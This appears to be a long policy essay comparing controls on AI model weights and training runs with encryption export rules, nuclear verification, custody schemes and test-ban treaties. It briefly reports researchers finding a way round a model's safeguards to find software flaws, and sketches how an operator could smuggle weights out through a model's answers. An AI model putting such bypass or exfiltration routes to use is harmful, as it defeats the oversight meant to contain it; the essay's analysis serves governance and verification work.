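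Closed weights are easier to protect than encryption in one important way. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics and run it on any computer, but a leading model's weights have to be trained, and foreign competitors must spend a great deal on chips to train something as good. As open-weight models get closer to the closed ones, export controls on weights will look more like the controls on encryption.

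The encryption dispute also raised a constitutional problem. In 1999 a US appeals court held that source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include speech protections. The issue would matter most for a ban on publishing weights.

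The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote a tool, EternalBlue, to break into computers through it. The agency lost control of the tool, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Four weeks later it helped the WannaCry virus, which Washington blames on North Korea, to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June the Russian NotPetya attack also used it and, by a White House estimate, did about $10 billion of damage.

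The NSA has more money and expertise for security than any AI company, yet it could not keep its EternalBlue exploit secret. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers, the group that published the exploit, got it. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which issued a patch a month before the exploit appeared online, so the victims of later attacks were largely people who had not installed the patch. This is a good argument for requiring states to report lost weights quickly, though a warning would help less after the theft of a model that can look for new flaws.

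The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had used a version of another NSA tool about a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed it from traffic captured during an American attack, which would not have required theft. Distillation similarly copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

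### Exporting a model and giving access to it

A customer who receives a closed model's weights can copy them, retrain them, remove the refusals and keep using the model whatever the seller later decides. Other customers only send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers, as with ChatGPT. The developer can see their questions, block some of them and cut the customers off. These customers cannot copy the weights, though they may reproduce some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

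In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse applications, but companies could still send the weights to most users in 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

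The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the strongest open one. The second exemption made sense because restricting a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But it meant that a Chinese company could free American models from control by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS formally removed it only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The licence requirement for weights was therefore never properly tested. It failed for political reasons, which does not show that it could not work for the few companies that train such models.

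The second attempt restricted access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. This extends the old rule about blueprints to people who use a model without seeing its weights. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

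The alarm began when researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said the method was simple and would work on other public models. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

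The order's legal basis was also doubtful because it treated access to a hosted model as an export, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. That advice was about renting computers rather than using a model, but the reasoning is similar.

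The dispute lasted less than three weeks. The department first let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and then, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available only to American organisations that the government had approved, AP reported, so some restrictions remained after the licence requirement ended.

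Some less formal oversight remains. In early June, before the dispute began, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give federal testers early access and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures (Fortune, 2026). At the administration's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, but it said at the time that it did not believe this should become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

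Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on intangible goods such as software have done far worse than controls on physical ones. The encryption case and the pistol files support him. The June order worked differently because the weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control, so one letter was enough to withdraw two models worldwide that evening. No government could do this to Kimi K3, which anyone may download. But foreign customers learned from the order that Washington could cut them off without notice, which gives them a reason to prefer open-weight models.

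The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies does not control weights directly. Its threshold equals the computing power of roughly 760 advanced chips, by the White House's earlier conversion. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the rule to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer uses the chips to provide AI models to a Chinese company. The rule does not affect a Chinese company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips it already has.

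## Verifying that weights have been deleted

The last of the six assumptions behind stockpile limits is that destruction is lasting and that an owner can show it has happened. The INF Treaty came closest to meeting this assumption. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied only on satellites and other intelligence. Under the INF Treaty, each side also sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, 1,846 on the Soviet side and 846 on the American.

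In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the American team that watched the first elimination of a Soviet missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site in August 1988. The Soviet hosts had opened both ends of the missile's canister so that the inspectors could take measurements and check that the missile was an SS-20. Meanwhile, at an ammunition plant in Texas, Soviet inspectors watched Americans burn out the motors of Pershing missiles and crush the empty casings.

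These visits proved what had happened to the missiles on the treaty's lists. They could not stop anyone from building new ones, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building them. Both sides had also kept the nuclear devices from the missiles they destroyed.

Inspectors have never verified the dismantling of a nuclear warhead under a treaty. They would have to establish that the object entering the workshop was a real warhead and that all its nuclear material came out. Detailed radiation measurements could settle both points, but they would also reveal how much plutonium the warhead contains and how it is arranged. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light. But whoever builds the device could tamper with it, the warhead's owner to fake a result or the inspector to obtain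 the secret measurements.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. The owner secretly preloads a set of detectors with counts, and neutrons then pass through the warhead into them. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector, the owner preloads it with 700 so that it ends at 1,000, the total every detector should reach. A fake that added only 250 would leave it at 950. The inspector can check whether the totals match without learning that the warhead added 300. To deter the owner from preloading a set to match a fake, she randomly chooses which set to use on a reference warhead and which on the warhead due for dismantling. Early experiments used metal cubes instead of warheads.

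Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) would rely less on measuring warheads. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, they propose giving each warhead a cryptographic identifier and a "passport" that records every movement, and checking the entries against data from sensors on the equipment that handles warheads. They demonstrated part of the system in 2022, but no government has adopted it.

Arms control has never fully met the sixth assumption. Governments have proved that they destroyed particular missiles, but not that they destroyed warheads or that they had hidden nothing.

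### One copy and every copy

An owner who says it has deleted a model may mean that a particular copy is gone or that no copy remains anywhere. Cryptographers can prove the first claim for a given device.

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a way for small devices such as sensors to prove that they have erased their memory, and the principle also applies to a drive that holds weights. Suppose a 10-terabyte drive contains a 1-terabyte model. The inspector sends it 10 terabytes of random data, which takes a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second. Nobody can compress random data, so a drive that stores all of it has no room left for the weights. She then sends a short random key, asks for a fingerprint of the key and the data together, and compares the reply with the fingerprint she computes from her own copy. A drive that had kept the weights would lack a tenth of the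 data and could not compute the right fingerprint.

The inspector has to know the drive's true capacity, because solid-state drives normally contain more memory than advertised, to replace cells that wear out. She also has to disconnect the drive from every other machine. Otherwise it could send the random data to one of them, keep the weights, and retrieve the data when she asked for it. If the owner doesn't need the drive again, shredding it is simpler.

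Inspectors can confirm the identity of a weight file before it is erased more easily than they can confirm the identity of a warhead before it is dismantled. The file's owner can compute its fingerprint and match it to a treaty register without showing anyone the weights.

However, no proof of this kind can show that no copy remains. Suppose the owner copied the file to another drive an hour before the inspector arrived. No test of the original drive could reveal the copy, because the drive would be the same whether or not the copy existed.

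Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in 2020 how someone could prove that they had deleted an encrypted message stored in quantum states, which nobody can copy without knowing how they were prepared. This method wouldn't work for weights in use on today's AI chips, which need them as ordinary numbers that can be copied.

### Production records in South Africa

Inspectors have sometimes gained confidence that nothing remains by working out how much could have existed. South Africa built six nuclear devices, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but did not disclose the bombs until 24 March 1993. By then the IAEA had spent more than a year on what Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, calls the "completeness investigation".

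PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of dialogues from an American national laboratory, uses South Africa to distinguish completeness from correctness. A declaration is correct if everything on it is where the state says it is, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the declared stores, but they need evidence about the past to check completeness.

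South Africa let IAEA inspectors into every site they asked to see, including closed ones, and gave them a history of the uranium that had passed through its plants. According to the IAEA, its team welcomed the first operating records from the pilot enrichment plant, which had made the uranium for South Africa's bombs, but judged them insufficient.

Such records are useful because an enrichment plant cannot create uranium-235 and only splits the incoming supply between a product and a much larger quantity of waste. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kg of uranium-235, and leaves 99.65 tonnes of waste that is still 0.40% uranium-235. The waste accounts for about 399 kg, so the other 312 kg must have gone into the product, enough for 350 kg of weapons-grade uranium. An operator who had declared only 300 kg would have to explain the difference. However,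 an error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the waste would shift the estimate of uranium-235 in the product by 10 kg, two-fifths of the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

In 1993 the agency concluded that the amount the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. *South Africa* (2023), an archived summary of the news at the time, records the government's claim that it had already destroyed every component of the programme, including drawings and computer software. The agency could not check the designs in the same way, because comparing the plant's inputs and outputs could not show whether an engineer had kept a copy on a floppy disk.

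A developer also has production records, including the chip-hours its data centres had available, the electricity they used, the training logs and the memories of its staff. Inspectors could use these for compute accounting of the kind Baker and colleagues propose, to test whether a state has declared all its large models, at least for the period in which they trust the records.

Those records cannot put an upper limit on the number of copies. If South Africa's plant made 350 kg of uranium, there were 350 kg to find, but a cluster that trained one model may have left one copy or ten thousand. The closest equivalent of a uranium balance would be a log of every time a machine read the weights file and sent it somewhere. The owner normally keeps that log and could edit it. South Africa's records also only had to be roughly right, since an error of a few kilograms could hide less uranium than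 one bomb needs, whereas one missing line in a copying log can hide a copy of the whole model.

### The Tinner files

Switzerland once tried to destroy every copy of a set of files. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized papers and more than 1,000 megabytes of computer files from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, Swiss engineers who had worked for the Khan network. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reports that the seized material included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in the design found in Libya.

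On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered prosecutors and police to destroy everything they had seized, including all copies, by the end of the year. Officials collected the files from several government offices and destroyed them under IAEA supervision, according to Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found another set in his own office's archive. The Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of the Swiss parliament's oversight committees, describes how it got there. In 2006, while copying their final report for their own use, the police asked the prosecutors whether they wanted a set too. To avoid copying it later, someone in the administration accepted, but did not tell the prosecutor. The office was short of space, so the report and its 39 binders went into the archive, where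 everyone forgot about them. The officials had also missed copies that had reached two federal courts through appeals.

The Swiss government wanted the files gone, controlled the offices that held them and was dealing mostly with paper, yet it still overlooked some binders. A state that secretly wanted to keep a model would make it much harder to find than those binders were.

They also had no control over copies abroad. Crail writes that investigators had reportedly found the same electronic design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it, and asked how the authorities could recover designs if they did not know who had them.

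Another parliamentary report, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Tinner* (2009), criticised the cabinet for destroying evidence in a criminal case that was still open. The United States had suggested giving the weapon designs to a state entitled to hold them, which would have let Swiss investigators keep consulting them, but the cabinet never considered this. Deleting a model after an accident could similarly prevent anyone from finding out why it behaved as it did.

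When Switzerland asked the IAEA to take the rediscovered designs, the agency declined and called destruction the surest way to keep them from anyone else. The government kept most of the copies until the judgments in the Tinners' trial were final. In 2013 officials destroyed them with IAEA representatives present, except for a few enrichment documents the agency had asked for, as Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports.

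### Smallpox

Smallpox virus resembles model weights more closely than most weapons do, because anyone with a sample and a suitable laboratory can grow more. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks or sent them to one of two authorised repositories. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other has been at a Russian institute in Siberia since 1994. WHO teams inspect both.

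In July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington discovered six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in at least two. The United States had run one of the two authorized smallpox repositories for decades without knowing about this other stock.

WHO members have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the official smallpox stocks. Those who want to keep them point out that scientists may need the virus to develop treatments and that nobody can be sure every other sample is gone. The case for destruction as a permanent solution also weakened in 2018, when Canadian researchers reported re-creating horsepox, a related virus, in the laboratory.

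Even so, the two-repository system has worked well. The last known cases of smallpox were in 1978, after a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England. The vials near Washington harmed nobody, partly because nobody knew about them. The WHO has never been able to prove that no other stocks exist, but it knows who may lawfully hold the virus and where, so anyone else found with it has broken the rule.

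### Custody from the moment of creation

States could confine a model's weights to a few monitored sites from the start of training until deletion, rather than try to prove later that no copy remains. This proposal is usually called custody. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar approach promising for monitoring inference, which is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watch that data centre closely.

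Monitors would have to take custody weeks before training ends. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. If they save it every four hours during a 100-day run, they end up with 600 files, and the last few dozen are nearly as good as the final model.

The site would need tight control over everything that can carry data. Operators could limit and record network traffic in and out, and shred old drives on the premises. Guards could search people for storage devices as they leave. Because the other party suspects the owner, some of the monitors would have to come from the rival state or a neutral body and use equipment that both sides had examined. The same rules would have to cover a backup site and every version made by post-training.

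Under these conditions, inspectors could verify deletion. If every copy had stayed in two buildings since its creation, they could erase or shred all the drives in both, and the claim that no copy remains would be as reliable as the custody had been.

Encrypting the weights, as described earlier, could simplify this last step. If the weights had never left the chips unencrypted and a sealed device held the only key, destroying that device would make every copy useless, wherever it was. The parties could then again verify deletion by watching a physical object being destroyed. But the key may be only 32 bytes long, which makes it even easier to copy than the weights, so the parties would have to be sure that it had never existed outside the device.

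A dishonest operator could smuggle out the weights in the site's answers to customers. The developer's cluster described earlier could produce about 10¹² tokens a day, or roughly 4 terabytes of text. If the operator used 1% of those answers to carry pieces of the weights, 40 gigabytes would leave each day and a 1-terabyte model would be out in 25 days. Monitors could look for this by rerunning a random sample of the questions and comparing the answers, but customers could still distil the model from honest answers. A model that serves no outside customers would be easier to guard, but few companies would train one on those terms.

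Pomper and colleagues describe two ways to cheat on their closed system for warheads. A state could make new warheads outside it or handle undeclared ones inside it. The AI equivalent of the first is a secret training run at an undeclared site. Custody cannot detect such a run, and only a count of chips might reveal it. Keeping the best models in two or three buildings would also make those buildings targets for spies, so they would need the highest RAND security level, which no company could reach when RAND defined it. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraints could centralise power, and custody would give a great deal of power to whoever controls the buildings.

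Custody also has to begin before anyone copies the weights. The IAEA reached South Africa after the bombs were gone and could still reconstruct what the enrichment plant had produced since the 1970s. But if monitors reached a data centre a day after somebody had copied the weights, they might guard it perfectly for twenty years and never learn of the copy. For models that already exist, custody can therefore only lower the chance of further copies, and it is pointless for open-weight models because anyone can already download them.

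### The cost of retraining

Suppose a state honestly deletes a model but keeps the training data, the code and the staff. To replace the model, it has to train another. In the earlier example, the original run took 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 days on 11,600 chips. Repeating that run at the 2023 rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour would cost about $156 million. The new weights would be different numbers, but the new model should have similar abilities.

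The cost falls over time if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The table assumes that the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year and that the price of a chip-hour stays the same.

| Years after deletion | FLOP needed | Days on 11,600 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100 | $156 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33 | $52 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 | $17 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | $1.9 million |

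Soon after the fourth year, the run would fall below the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty. By then, unless the agreement also slowed research, deletion would have lost most of its effect even if nobody had cheated.

In the early years, however, inspectors might be able to detect a large retraining run, because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The state would have to hide the run or break the agreement openly. A warning of 100 days is much shorter than the roughly one year that the 2015 Iran deal aimed for, but it would still give other governments time to act. The possibility of retraining might even make a state more willing to delete a model, since it could rebuild the model if the agreement collapsed.

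A state that secretly kept a copy could restore the model in about 13 minutes, without a training run for anyone to detect. Under an agreement to delete, an honest party would therefore lose millions of dollars and months of work, while a cheater would lose almost nothing. Inspectors who could not find the file might still notice the chips if the state ran the model on a large scale.

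## Limits on creation: nuclear test bans and training runs

The fourth assumption behind stockpile limits is that replacing an item takes slow, visible production. It fails for the second copy of a model, which takes minutes to make. It may hold for the first, because training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Many people who want an agreement on AI would therefore leave the copies alone and limit training. Their argument goes like this:

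1. Once a model exists, nobody can reliably control its copies.
2. Creating a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a large event that other governments can see.
3. Training largely fixes what the model can do.
4. So an agreement should limit training.

The point about copies is mostly right, given how easily people have leaked, published and imitated models. A government can still order a company to switch off a model that only the company holds, however. The claims about visibility and fixed ability are more doubtful. Arms control offers some relevant experience, because states have limited nuclear tests for more than sixty years.

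### What a test produces

Testing a new type of warhead destroys it but leaves measurements that show whether the design worked. If it did, the state can build hundreds of warheads from the design, or give it to an ally, without using it up. In this respect, a tested design is like a file of model weights. A test ban tries to stop states from obtaining such a design in the first place, which makes it the closest arms control equivalent to a limit on training.

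Limits on AI training are only partly comparable to nuclear test bans. A state with a tested design still needs fissile material for every warhead, which can limit its arsenal even if a test ban fails, but a limit on training has no similar backup.

### Three bans in thirty-three years

| Treaty | What it bans | What it permits | Closest rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests | A ban on the kinds of training run that are easiest to see |
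| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests | A ceiling in FLOP |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Keeping warheads, and research without a nuclear explosion | A ban on all training of new models |

Fallout was the original reason for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Three years later the United States carried out the first underground test that contained all its radioactive products, which gave weapons designers a way to keep testing without fallout.

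The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. In August, the month it was signed, American officials began preparing higher-yield underground tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground tests by all countries over the next three decades, or about one a week. They conclude that the treaty did not constrain weapons development, at least by the superpowers. It did end most of the fallout. A ban on only the most visible training runs could fail in the same way, since developers would have a strong reason to learn to train less visibly.

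The 1974 threshold of 150 kilotons was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A report by the US National Academies describes the monitoring problem as estimating the yields of the largest Soviet explosions. Seismologists infer the yield from the strength of the tremor, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants depend on the rock. Published values are roughly a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan. A tremor of magnitude 6.0 therefore indicates about 370 kilotons in Nevada but only about 117 in Kazakhstan, which is within the limit. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations, partly because American analysts had not corrected enough for this difference. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and both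 ratified the treaty in 1990.

A ceiling in FLOP would raise a similar problem. Monitors can measure a data centre's electricity more easily than its arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic per unit of electricity depends on the chips. Suppose a chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then uses about 390 megawatt-hours. Chips that are twice as efficient would use half as much, so a monitor who assumed the less efficient chips would underestimate the run by a factor of two.

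The comprehensive treaty has no threshold. Its members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), which puts the total number of ratifications at 179.

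States have nevertheless largely stopped testing. They have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. This restraint is now under strain. The United States accuses China and Russia of secretly conducting very small tests, which both deny, and Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

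### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 a dispute over inspections prevented a comprehensive ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow feared that the inspectors would spy.

The dispute over how many inspections to allow arose partly from a misunderstanding. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, informally and without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department, but the Soviets thought he had offered two to four. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December to accept the lower figure, and Kennedy replied that nobody had offered it. In February 1963 Washington reduced its demand to seven, according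 to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, while Moscow would consider only two or three. Khrushchev withdrew even that offer in July, and the negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that this removed the need for inspections. The negotiators then finished the treaty in 12 days.

In 1958 experts from both sides discussed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Estimates of how many events would remain unidentified each year ranged from 20 on the Soviet side to 100 on the American. To show how much four more inspections would have helped, the table gives the chance that inspectors choosing at random among these events would visit any particular one.

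| Unidentified events a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Soviet estimate) | 15% | 35% |
| 100 (American estimate) | 3% | 7% |

Inspectors would not have chosen at random, so their real chances were better. But the two governments' disagreement about the number of events affected the odds more than their disagreement about the number of visits.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley argues that negotiators of limits on training runs would have to make similar judgments, such as how large a secret run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Daley expects opponents to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that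 nobody can verify an agreement.

### Better instruments

In 1958, scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER test. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away, but revised the distance to 3,700 km after scientists protested. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more.

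The failure of the talks prompted both superpowers to spend heavily on seismology. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the proposed network. They estimate that the network would have made monitoring about ten times better than Washington had asked for. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports a further improvement of about tenfold in distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, which left less than about one doubtful event a year.

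The CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the comprehensive test ban treaty, runs a network of sensors that detect tremors, underwater sound, and low-frequency sound and radioactive material in the air. In February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were in operation. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Baker found no known major failure in this system.

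Very small tests remain hard to verify. The American accusation against China concerns 22 June 2020, when the network recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart near the Lop Nur test site. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO said its data alone could not establish their cause. Inspectors can visit such sites under the treaty only after it enters into force. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026.

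A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. In 1966 the United States exploded a device with a yield of 380 tonnes in a cavity left by an earlier test in Mississippi, and the tremor was about 70 times weaker than it would otherwise have been. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports an experiment with ordinary explosives meant to help American scientists recognise such tests.

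### What the bans left alone

Test bans did not reduce any country's arsenal. The nuclear powers kept every warhead they had already designed and could build more of the same types. The National Research Council found that they had maintained their arsenals without testing, and that Russia and China had also modernised theirs.

The bans also did little to stop states from building simple weapons. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design, because its physicists were confident it would work, and South Africa built its six devices without a nuclear test. A test ban mostly restrains states that want weapons smaller or more powerful than those they already know how to make.

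Research short of a nuclear explosion continued too. From 1997 to 2012 the United States held 27 subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013). The US government says the treaty allows these experiments. Similarly, AI developers can stay below a training threshold while they train a series of small models, measure how test scores rise with computation, and estimate what a larger run would achieve. Such estimates are less useful to AI developers than to weapons designers, who already have working warheads, because an AI developer still has to do the large run to get the large model.

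A training limit that exempted existing models would treat them as the test bans treated existing warheads, with the effects on fairness and obsolescence described earlier. The bans mattered because the nuclear powers were still improving their weapons. A training limit would matter because developers are still improving their models, but it would hold back progress only if they could not improve existing models in other ways.

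### Two kinds of training limit

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes a threshold approach with several steps. The last column of the table shows how many chips it would take to reach each amount of computation in 30 days, if each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Computation | Rule in the draft treaty | Chips needed to reach the lower limit in 30 days |
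|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | None |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state must report the run before it starts | 4 |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 390 |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | 39 |

*Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, would require a state reporting a run to hand over the training code and give officials of a new international agency supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend its review. During the run, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Its technical staff could change the thresholds, and two-thirds of its executive council could allow exceptions, such as for medical technology.

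Daley analyses a much milder rule. In his example, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. Both can keep training, but they would get warning of each other's progress, which might spare them an expensive emergency response to a surprise. Cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-resistant records, and a joint body would compare these with lists of chips.

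Daley's rule requires less of each state, but both must still want it. He concedes that a government expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to warn its rival. Monitors' access is another obstacle, because in checking that a run stayed below a threshold, they might learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. If states respond by sharing less data, their rivals become less certain and demand more access. Software that is better at finding cheating does not necessarily help, because it is also better at extracting secrets from the same records.

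### How visible is a training run?

Daley argues that monitors can watch training, at least for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished. This is convincing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 11,600 chips, but much less so at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size needs about 390 chips for a month and would cost roughly $1.6 million at the 2023 rental price. The chips would draw about half a megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building can supply. Nobody would notice such a run from a satellite, so the draft depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are and how they are being used.

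The drafters had a reason to set the ceiling low. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a fall of nearly two-thirds a year. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, fits the estimate. It uses 37 billion of its weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes

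6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, used about six times as much computation in training.

To hold ability constant, a treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its ceiling. At a fall of two-thirds a year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 1.2 × 10²² after four years, a run that five chips can complete in a month. The forecast is very uncertain. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the ceiling after four years could be anywhere from about 10²¹ to 9 × 10²² FLOP. Across that range, monitors would have to look for much smaller runs than at the start.

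A one-kiloton explosion in a given kind of rock shakes the ground as much in 2026 as it did in 1963, so every improvement in instruments has let seismologists detect smaller tests. The computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so monitors of training runs would have to detect runs a third as large every year to keep up.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that it would also slow efficiency gains. Researchers find new methods partly by running large experiments, and a ceiling would prevent many of these. Another article of the draft treaty would restrict research on training methods. But a ban on research would be far harder to verify than a ban on large runs, since a few people with a whiteboard can do a good deal of it.

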